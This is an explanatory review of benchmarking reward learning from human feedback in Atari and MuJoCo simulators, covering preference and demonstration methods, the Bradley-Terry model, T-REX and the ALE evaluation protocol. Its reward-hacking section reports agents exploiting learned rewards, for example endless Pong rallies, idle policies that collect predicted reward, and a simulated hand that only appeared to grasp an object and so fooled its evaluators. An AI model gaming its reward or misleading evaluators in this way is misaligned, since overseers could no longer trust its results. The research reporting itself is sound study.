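# Benchmarking reward learning from human feedback in simulated environments, and the role of the Arcade Learning Environment protocol

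## What is reward learning, and why is it tested in games and simulators?

Reward learning trains an artificial agent on a goal inferred from human feedback instead of one written down as a formula. The feedback can be choices between two samples of behaviour, recordings of someone doing the task, or ratings. Reward learning is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success, the reward. Ordinarily a programmer writes the rule that produces this signal, but in reward learning a second program, the reward model, learns the rule from this feedback. Much of the literature uses the terms preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the broader term.

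Researchers use reward learning because people can recognise many goals more easily than they can program them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A robot rewarded according to a simple formula over its sensor readings will often satisfy the formula and leave the table dirty. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes as maximising the reward without carrying out the intended task.

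Researchers mostly test these methods in video games and physics simulators, where someone has already programmed a reward. This reward is useful because researchers can hide it from the agent during training, then use it at the end to measure how well the agent performs.

### Reinforcement learning in one game of Breakout

In Breakout, a game for the Atari 2600 console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. Researchers connect a learning program to the game through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software interface to an Atari emulator. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced ALE in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The program is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, here an image of the screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and picks an action.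 The console's joystick allows 18 actions, of which Breakout needs four: do nothing, fire, move right and move left (Farama Foundation, *Breakout*). The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

After each action, the environment also sends a reward. ALE typically computes it as the change in score since the last frame, so in Breakout it is zero on most steps and positive when the ball breaks a brick, by an amount that depends on the brick's colour. An episode of Breakout is one game, from reset until the player loses all five lives. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode or a shorter stretch of play. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a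 point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, in the standard formulation given in *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning.

None of this shows which of the agent's many earlier paddle movements earned the point, so the agent needs a great deal of practice. Games are convenient because the emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with the console's 60, so an hour of play can take as little as 36 seconds.

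### Preferences, demonstrations and the training loop

If the agent never receives the score, someone has to convey the goal in another way. Researchers mainly use two methods.

A preference is a person's judgement of which of two segments is better, or that they are equal. Segments are short stretches of the agent's behaviour, often one or two seconds long. Christiano and colleagues gave the people who judged Breakout a one-line guide: hit the ball with the paddle, break the blocks, and don't let the ball drop off the bottom of the screen. They also told the judges to consider only what happens in the segment and ignore how many lives the agent has left.

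A demonstration is a recording of a person or a trained agent doing the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reference for optimal behaviour, which the teacher gives without looking at any particular attempt by the agent. Inferring a reward from such recordings is called inverse reinforcement learning. Some studies also compare demonstrations and other feedback with ratings, such as a score from 1 to 10 for a single segment.

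A demonstration contains far more information than a preference, but someone must be able to produce it. Kaufmann and colleagues list other difficulties: many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. Preferences require less skill. Someone who cannot keep the Breakout ball in play for a minute can still see which of two clips went better. However, each answer conveys hardly more than one bit of information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work showing that reward models fitted to comparisons are therefore prone to causal confusion, in which the model rewards something that merely accompanies success.

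With preferences, training runs in a loop. The agent first plays using its current policy, which is close to random at the start. The software picks pairs of segments from the recordings and shows them to a person to compare. It then fits the reward model, usually a neural network that predicts a reward for every step, to the person's answers. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the predicted reward in place of the score. The improved agent keeps playing, which produces new segments to compare. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, these processes run in parallel, so the agent does not wait for the person.

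An agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, or 54,000 in an hour of play, which is too many for a person to score. Instead, the person answers some hundreds or thousands of questions, and the reward model scores everything else. The questions and the reward model's training continue as the agent improves, because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips never showed. The reinforcement learning algorithm therefore has to cope with a reward that changes while the agent is learning from it.

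A reward model can also learn from demonstrations. Metz and colleagues treat each demonstration as preferred to a segment of random behaviour, and fit the reward model to these comparisons as they would to a person's preferences.

### From preferences to a reward: the Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward model to preferences requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward of taking action $a_t$ on observation $o_t$, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of these predictions over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

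$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\hat R(\sigma^2) - \hat R(\sigma^1)\big)}.$$

In one Breakout clip the agent breaks three bricks, and in another it breaks two. If the reward model currently predicts returns of 3 and 2 for these clips, the predicted probability that the person picks the first is $e^3 / (e^3 + e^2) \approx 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) \approx 0.73$.

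The person then answers, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fared:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i} \big[\, m_i \ln p_i + (1 - m_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \,\big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment of pair $i$, and $m_i$ records the actual answer: 1 for the first segment, 0 for the second, or 0.5 if the person called them equal. If the person picks the first segment, this pair adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the person picks the second, it adds $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. Training changes the network to lower the total loss, and an unexpected answer has a stronger effect because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Over many answers, the predicted rewards settle at values that make the person's choices likely.

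*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of how a person chooses between two options. The person perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks the one that looks larger. The formula results if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

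The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns, so returns of 103 and 102 give a probability of 0.73, like any other pair that differs by 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preferences can therefore identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. This doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it may affect training. In a game that can end early, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step encourages the agent to stay alive, while adding a negative one encourages it to die quickly.

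The model makes stronger assumptions too. Because it sums rewards without discounting, it treats people as indifferent to when in the clip something good happens. It also rules out systematic cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although Kaufmann and colleagues note that real preferences can contain them.

### The hidden-reward test

In the standard experiment, researchers take a task with a programmed reward (the "true reward") and withhold that reward from the agent. This takes some care in Atari, because the games show the score on the screen. The researchers collect feedback, run the training loop, and then let the trained agent act and measure its return under the true reward. Christiano and colleagues reason that if a reward function generated the preferences, an agent that has learned from them should earn a high return under that function, ideally almost as high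 as an agent trained on it directly. The directly trained agent is therefore the reference for comparison. *SENIOR* (2025), a study of robot tasks, treats its performance as the upper limit, though Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on a learned reward occasionally do better, perhaps because the learned reward gives them more frequent guidance.

One benefit of testing in a simulator is a score that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the finished agent and costs less than a panel of judges. For example, *PB$^2$* (2025) scores its simulated walking tasks by the hidden reward and reports the mean and spread over ten seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run.

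The true reward can also replace the person during training. A scripted teacher is a program that looks up the true returns of two segments and picks the higher one, with or without simulated errors. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, call it standard in the field to generate preferences from a reward that the learner never sees. Metz and colleagues built five datasets of 10,000 segments for each of ten environments. At four seconds a judgement, roughly the pace of Christiano's labellers, people would have needed more than 550 hours to judge every segment once. But with a scripted teacher, the same function generates the feedback and scores the result. A high score then shows that the method can recover a known function from sparse feedback, but not whether people would have given the same feedback.

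With human feedback, the test rests on a different assumption, that the programmed reward is what the person wants. This assumption can fail in Breakout. Suppose the three bricks in the first clip are a low-scoring colour and the two in the second are a high-scoring one. A person asked to look for broken blocks will pick the first clip, but the true reward is higher for the second, so an agent that learned the person's wishes perfectly would lose points. Bellemare and colleagues found a cruder mismatch in Tennis, where doing nothing scored better than any of their learning agents because an agent that doesn't play loses no points.

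Recent studies with human labellers have found the same gap. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports comparisons in which most labellers preferred the segment with the lower true return, because a segment that scores well can look clumsy to a viewer. The study had only five volunteers, but they could see the returns on the screen, which if anything should have made them favour the higher-scoring segment. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns. Even so, agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones, so mismatches between individual ratings and returns need not greatly lower an agent's final score.

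### The suites, and why they are still in use

Five families of environments recur in this research. Atari refers to the several dozen console games available through ALE, in which the agent sees the screen and controls a joystick. MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose best-known tasks reward jointed figures, such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant", mainly for moving forward. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as opening a door, closing a window or pressing a handle. Procgen is a set of sixteen arcade-style games whose levels are generated by a program, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played. In the driving simulator highway-env, the agent drives a car and must keep up with motorway traffic, merge into it or cross a roundabout.

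The same method now trains language models. The prompt takes the place of the observation, and the response takes the place of the action. Annotators compare two responses, and developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to their choices. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. But a chatbot has no true reward to check the result against. Nobody has programmed the correct score for a polite email, so, as Zeng and colleagues describe, developers judge a model by how often human raters or other models prefer its answers to a rival's, which is another measure of preference. Simulators provide an independent measure and spare researchers the cost of recruiting people. According to a review that *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites, fewer than half of the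 algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were ever tested on participants other than their authors. Simulators also allow controlled comparisons that would be hard to run with people. *MAVRL* (2026) tests demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals under a fixed feedback budget, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) scripts a population of users with conflicting preferences about how a MuJoCo robot should move. Even *PrefMoE* (2026), which collects preferences from crowdworkers for simulated walking and maze tasks, uses the simulator's own reward to score the agents.

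## What did the first Atari tests of human feedback find?

Before 2017, researchers had mostly tried learning from human comparisons on small problems, where the reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried it with deep neural networks on Atari games and MuJoCo tasks, and their agents learned most of these tasks from at most five hours of human feedback. Later studies also used Atari but added demonstrations, which are recordings of play. The demonstrations came from an expert in 2018 and from mostly poor players in 2019. Each study used a slightly different list of games, which strongly affected the conclusions about demonstrations.

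### Comparisons alone: eight robot tasks and seven games

On each of eight MuJoCo tasks, people compared 700 pairs of 1.5-second clips. In parallel experiments, an error-free script labeled 350, 700 or 1,400 pairs. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in every task, and with 1,400 scripted labels they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

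Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except in Ant, where they were more useful. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright, and this guided the agent better than the programmed reward's small bonus for staying upright. At least part of the advantage therefore came from the instructions, which the scripted teacher didn't have. The human results also rest on less evidence, since each comes from a single run, while the scripted results average five. In two tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short.

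Christiano and colleagues used the same seven Atari games as Mnih and colleagues had in 2013: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Contractors played each game for five minutes before answering questions about clips of the agent, with 5,500 questions per game. The first 500 questions concerned an untrained agent. After $T$ frames of training, the rate of new questions was roughly proportional to $5\times10^6/(T+5\times10^6)$, so it fell to half its initial value by 5 million frames and a tenth by 45 million. The paper lists the scripted teacher's budgets for Atari as 350, 700 and 1,400, but this looks like an error carried over from MuJoCo, because the Atari results it discusses use 3,300 and 5,500 labels.

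The method allows for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 5%, so a single answer can add at most $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss.

Scripted answers worked well in some games and poorly in others. In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to the results of training on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually came close to those results but learned more slowly. They never matched them in Space Invaders or Breakout, although they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. In Enduro, a car race in which the player scores by overtaking, the agent almost never overtook anyone by chance, so the scripted teacher had little to reward.

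Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on scripted answers, or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer scripted answers. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, human answers worked much better than scripted ones. People tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent beat one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, call the Enduro result superhuman, but write that in Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all". Their description of Breakout is harsher than the original paper's, perhaps because they had the human-labelled runs in mind.

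Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels much further, because labels already cost about as much as computing.

### Ablations and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, using scripted labels throughout. Collecting all the labels at the start of training worked notably badly, for reasons discussed below under reward hacking. The full method trained three reward models and requested labels for the pairs of clips on which they disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

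Other ablations varied the form of the feedback. In the robot tasks, training on single frames took considerably more comparisons than training on clips to reach the same result. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and even very short clips took people some time to understand. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length. They also trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely. In Atari, where the software reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

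All of these tasks already had a reward, so Christiano and colleagues also tried some that did not. They trained the one-legged hopper to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during this training. It also reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. With 800 comparisons, the two-legged "cheetah" learned to move forward on one leg. With 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves and judged the outcome from videos, so these results show what the method can do but don't measure its reliability.

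### Adding expert demonstrations

An agent that learns only from comparisons has to find good behaviour by chance before anyone can prefer it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to solve this by first showing the agent expert play. They used the seven earlier games except Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents explore these games badly without help.

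The recordings came from an expert game tester who played three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate them using DQfD, a form of deep Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the future return of each action, and DQfD adds a penalty unless the expert's action rates higher than the alternatives by a fixed margin. The agent then practised for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play, while a reward model learned from comparisons between clips. The full budget was 6,800 labels, and the reduced budgets were 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Some runs also used up to 1,000 automatic labels, made by pairing clips from the agent's early attempts with clips from the recordings and marking the expert's clip as better.

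The table gives average scores with the full budget of scripted labels. The combined runs include automatic labels. The last column shows DQfD's scores with access to the true reward.

| Game | Expert | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
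| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues give three counts of the games in which adding preferences to imitation beat imitation alone. In the results section, they report a win in eight of nine games, all except Private Eye, which is the count for the comparison as a whole. In the abstract they report seven, which matches a remark in the discussion about what roughly 1,000 comparisons can do, so this is the count for the smallest budget. In six games, the combination won under every condition tested.

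Imitation was a weak baseline in most of these games. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which introduced DQfD and supplied the recordings, pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in every game.

Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye needed demonstrations because their rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores underground rooms full of traps and has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all. An untrained agent never does this, so both clips in nearly every pair have a true return of zero. The scripted teacher labels these pairs as ties, which only train the reward model to give both clips the same reward, so adding more of them doesn't help. A few episodes of expert play bring the agent to parts of the game where clips differ in return. At 15 steps a second, the Montezuma's Revenge recordings last only 20 minutes in total, while 6,800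 comparisons take about nine hours at the labellers' pace of 750 an hour.

Even so, the agent reached less than a tenth of the expert's score in Montezuma's Revenge. Giving the agent the true reward raised its score only to 4,640, so the learned reward cannot explain most of the shortfall. In Private Eye, adding preferences to demonstrations seriously damaged performance unless the automatic labels were included. Most ordinary comparisons in this game are also ties, and the automatic labels probably helped because they are not ties.

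Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro because the margin penalty kept pulling the agent towards the choices of an expert who was not very good at the game. Agents in every condition outscored the expert. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the penalty, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Automatic labels caused a similar problem in Breakout, because the expert never used the best-known strategy, which is to tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

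Across all nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A single episode often gave much of the benefit.

### Human labels in the nine games

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the combined experiment with contractors in place of the scripted teacher. The contractors did better than the scripted teacher only in Beam Rider. They did about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

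The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. When the researchers added errors at similar rates to scripted labels, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that people rewarded something other than the score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than winning points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and hitting it easily on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

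People also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be moving in a promising direction. This backfired by creating what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeats a fruitless movement because the reward model gives it a high score. Christiano's labellers had got excellent results by rewarding partial progress in Enduro, where getting closer to the next car nearly always leads to points, but a promising direction in Montezuma's Revenge may not lead to any.

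The comparison was slightly uneven, though. The scripted teacher labelled new clips every 100,000 training steps, while the contractors labelled them only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, so an agent could follow a faulty reward for much longer before a person corrected it. Each condition with human labels also had only one run.

More recent work has got better results with human labels. In *OPRIDE* (2026), 15 people with gaming experience compared recordings from five Atari games. The method, which learns from a fixed dataset, outperformed the methods it was compared with in all five.

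### Learning from ranked failures

Both earlier experiments needed someone to answer questions throughout training, and DQfD also needed an expert. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presented T-REX, a method that needs only a handful of poor demonstrations, ranked from worst to best.

Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, which limits the agent to the demonstrator's level. T-REX instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If the reward model learns that better players break more bricks, an agent trained on that reward can break more bricks than any of them. The reward model is fitted with the same Bradley-Terry loss as before, but the ranking of demonstrations replaces a person's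 answers.

For each game, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved it at 12 stages, and recorded one episode from each. Twelve ranked episodes give $12 \times 11/2 = 66$ pairs, which is too few to train a neural network. They therefore cut 6,000 pairs of shorter pieces from the episodes, each 50 to 100 observations long, and assumed that the piece from the better episode was also better. This assumption is often wrong for individual pairs but works on average. They also never let the piece from the better episode start earlier than the other, which encourages a learned reward that rises as the game goes on. Enduro needed nearly complete episodes, because rewards learned from short pieces produced agents that scored nothing. They then trained an agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

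| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and more than twice as high in four. These scores somewhat overstate its typical performance because they come from the best of three seeds. In Qbert, the learned reward tracked the true one poorly, but the agent still got a very high score because it found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the pyramid, which no demonstration had shown.

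For the last column, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of episodes and picked the better one. The majority choice matched the true ranking 59% to 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. It failed completely in Enduro, where agreement was lowest.

Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with the combined method of Ibarz and colleagues, which used demonstrations that were on average 38 times better. In their table, T-REX still scored higher in Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest. They say the combined method used 3,400 labels, but the scores they quote come from the full schedule of 6,800, so the gap in human effort is even larger than they claim. T-REX was less successful on the Ant robot, where it travelled only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration in the better set.

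### Reward hacking in Atari reward models

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in its training data. An agent that keeps searching for more predicted reward will eventually behave in ways unlike that data, and may find behaviour that the model overvalues. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming, and all the Atari cases are examples of it. The paper distinguishes it from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

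In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start. In Pong, the reward model then penalized losing a point but did not reward winning one, and some agents trained on it kept the ball in play in endless, identical rallies.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this more systematically by freezing the reward model from their best run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. Although the reward model had already finished learning, in no game was the new agent significantly better than those trained alongside their reward model, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it was much worse. During training the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. This happened partly because the reward models matched the true reward well over 1,000 steps but only roughly over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the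 wrong moment.

The Atari tests found no lasting reward hacking while labelling continued, although scores sometimes fell temporarily as predicted reward rose. When an agent starts to exploit a loophole, the teacher sees clips of it and rates them lower, which changes the reward model. This works only if the teacher notices the problem. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators approved of this behaviour until the researchers added lines to the image that made depth easier to judge.

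T-REX gets no such corrections, because its labels are all collected before training. Its Pong agent also learned to prolong games rather than win them. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) examined the same weakness in Beam Rider, using T-REX's demonstrations. Better players survive longer, so a reward model can reproduce much of the ranking by giving a small reward for every step. The study tested this with a policy that does nothing, which survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, and scored zero. The policy's predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that scored 2,587 in the game.

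The method in that study, Bayesian REX, samples many reward functions that fit the ranking rather than choosing one, so it can also report a pessimistic estimate of a policy's return. For the idle Beam Rider policy, the 5th percentile of predicted return was −1,557, a clear warning. The estimate was less useful in Breakout, where a policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, higher than that of a weak policy that did play. An excellent policy that scored 401 got −370 because it played so differently from the demonstrations. Adding one ranked episode from each of these two Breakout policies fixed the problem, and the mean predicted return of the policy that never released the ball fell from 41.2 to −5.0.

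These failures limit what we can infer about a reward model from a high score. The agent and the reward model usually train together, so the final score measures the result of that joint training, and the resulting reward model may be useless for training another agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) also found such failures in simple grid-like problems and continuous control tasks, and they recommend that researchers routinely train new agents on their learned rewards.

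### How the choice of games shaped the verdict on demonstrations

In the six games that appear in both the 2017 and 2018 experiments, demonstrations clearly helped only in Qbert. They made no significant difference in Beam Rider, Breakout or Pong, did harm in Enduro, and possibly did harm in Seaquest. They helped greatly in all three new games, which Ibarz and colleagues had picked because agents could hardly learn them without demonstrations. The choice of games therefore affected how useful demonstrations appeared, since they were optional and somewhat risky in the 2017 games but essential in the new ones.

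The T-REX results depend in the same way on which games were tested. Brown and colleagues used the seven games from 2017 plus Hero, the only one where their agent scored zero. They tested Montezuma's Revenge separately from the main experiment, using recordings of novice human players, and T-REX scored zero although the best novice had scored 2,600. T-REX also failed at Ms. Pac-Man, another maze game. Ranked recordings can evidently replace an expert in shooting and paddle games, but there is little sign that they can in maze games.

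How hard a game is to explore also depends on the learning algorithm. Trained on comparisons alone, the A3C agent of Christiano and colleagues scored 0 in Enduro with 5,500 scripted labels, while the Q-learning agent of Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 with 6,800. If Ibarz and colleagues had kept A3C for their 2018 experiments, Enduro might well have needed demonstrations, as Montezuma's Revenge did.

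## Why did the Arcade Learning Environment need a standard protocol?

Two Atari scores are comparable only if both agents played under the same rules. A score depends on when an episode ends, how long the agent has trained, whether the emulator adds randomness, and which part of training the researchers report. By 2017, papers that used ALE differed so much on these points that three of its four creators joined three other researchers to propose a common evaluation protocol. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) sets out the rules and reports new scores for two standard algorithms in 60 games.

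The most serious problem was that ALE itself had no randomness, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of joystick movements. This matters for reward learning because a demonstration contains such a sequence.

### The original proposal

Bellemare and colleagues designed ALE to measure general ability. They wanted one agent that could learn dozens of different games from the screen, with no information about any particular game, whereas a chess program can owe its strength to its programmers' knowledge of chess. Atari games suited this purpose because they vary widely and people find them challenging. Outside developers had written the games for human players, so the researchers could not have shaped the tasks to suit their own algorithms, even by accident.

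Tuning can undermine this kind of test. Researchers choose an algorithm's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, before training. After enough trial and error on a set of games, they will find values that suit those games in particular. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned their algorithms on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and then tested them on 50 others. One of their methods, DISCO, which tries to pick out classes of objects on the screen, did well on the five tuning games but worse on the unseen ones.

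In each game, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning. Its result was its average score over those 500 episodes. Each episode lasted at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play.

### How the rules diverged

Hundreds of later papers used ALE, many with changes to these rules. Researchers still compared scores across papers, partly because rerunning someone else's algorithm takes a lot of computation. The usual training run of 200 million frames equals about 38 days of play at the console's normal speed, and a full comparison requires a run in each of 60 games.

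Researchers also differed in when they ended an episode. Bellemare and colleagues ended it when the game was over. In their 2015 work on the deep Q-network (DQN), Mnih and colleagues ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, but still used whole games for scoring. An agent values an action by the rewards that follow it within the episode, so under this rule it counts no rewards after a lost life. This can teach it to stay alive, but later work found that it can also lower the score. The rule also gives the agent game-specific information. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They also avoid tailoring the joystick actions to each game, so their agents choose among all 18 actions even in Breakout, where four would be enough.

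Researchers also stopped keeping tuning and test games apart. Some tuned hyperparameters on the whole suite, and others tuned them separately for each game. Machado and colleagues recommend returning to the split. Their own linear agent used settings from an earlier study that tuned on nine games. Those nine include all seven games that Christiano and colleagues used in their preference experiments, and three of the seven were already in the original tuning set. The usual test games for reward learning are therefore among the games Atari algorithms are best tuned for, and results on them may not carry over to other games.

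The amount of training is another source of confusion. If it is measured in episodes, 5,000 episodes with a limit of 18,000 frames each can add up to 90 million frames, but only 9 million if each game lasts 30 seconds. Better agents also tend to survive longer, so an agent that improves early gets more practice than its rivals, which widens its lead. Counting frames avoids this, provided everyone counts the same ones. Most Atari agents use frame skipping, in which the agent picks an action and the software repeats it for four or five frames. DQN's 50 million decisions, at four frames each, are 200 million frames. A training length of "50 million" can therefore mean 231 hours of play or 926, depending on whether the researchers counted frames or decisions. Machado and colleagues recommend counting every frame, including the skipped ones, and letting the last episode finish.

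### Centipede and the best policy

Papers also differed in how they turned a long training run into one score. Mnih and colleagues tested their agent at regular intervals during training, kept the policy that scored best, and reported its results. Many later papers did the same. Machado and colleagues show what reporting only the best policy can hide, using two agents that learned Centipede, a shooting game. One was DQN, and the other used Sarsa(λ), an older learning algorithm, with a linear formula over hand-designed features that describe where coloured blobs appear on the screen.

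| Frames of training | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,227 | 3,075 |
| 50 million | 12,968 | 2,280 |
| 100 million | 15,600 | 2,555 |
| 200 million | 1,189 | 2,839 |

By the best of these four scores, Sarsa beats DQN by a factor of five. But by the end of training, Sarsa's score has fallen by more than 90%, and DQN's is more than twice as high. The best score does not show this drop. The average over all of training, which some researchers had proposed instead, does not show it either, because Sarsa is far ahead for most of the run.

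The best score is also biased upwards. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 100 throughout training, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If researchers test the agent 20 times and report the highest result, that result will be about 119 on average. Testing the chosen policy again removes this bias, but not the instability.

Testing only once, after training, has a different weakness, which is that the score doesn't measure how quickly the agent learned. An agent could explore and play badly throughout training, then switch to its best behaviour for the test and still score highly.

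Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the preceding 100 episodes, both at the end of training and at earlier points. They report their own results at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. A hundred episodes are enough to keep a few lucky games from distorting the average, but few enough that the oldest still reflect the current policy. Because the reporting points are fixed in advance, researchers cannot pick a favourable moment. The earlier figures also let a group that can run only 10 million frames compare its results with the published ones.

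This rule lowers scores because the agent is still exploring when it earns them. Machado and colleagues therefore reduced DQN's final rate of random actions to 1%. The rule also reflects a preference for agents that keep improving. Someone who only wanted a good Centipede player could save the Sarsa policy at 100 million frames and ignore the later collapse.

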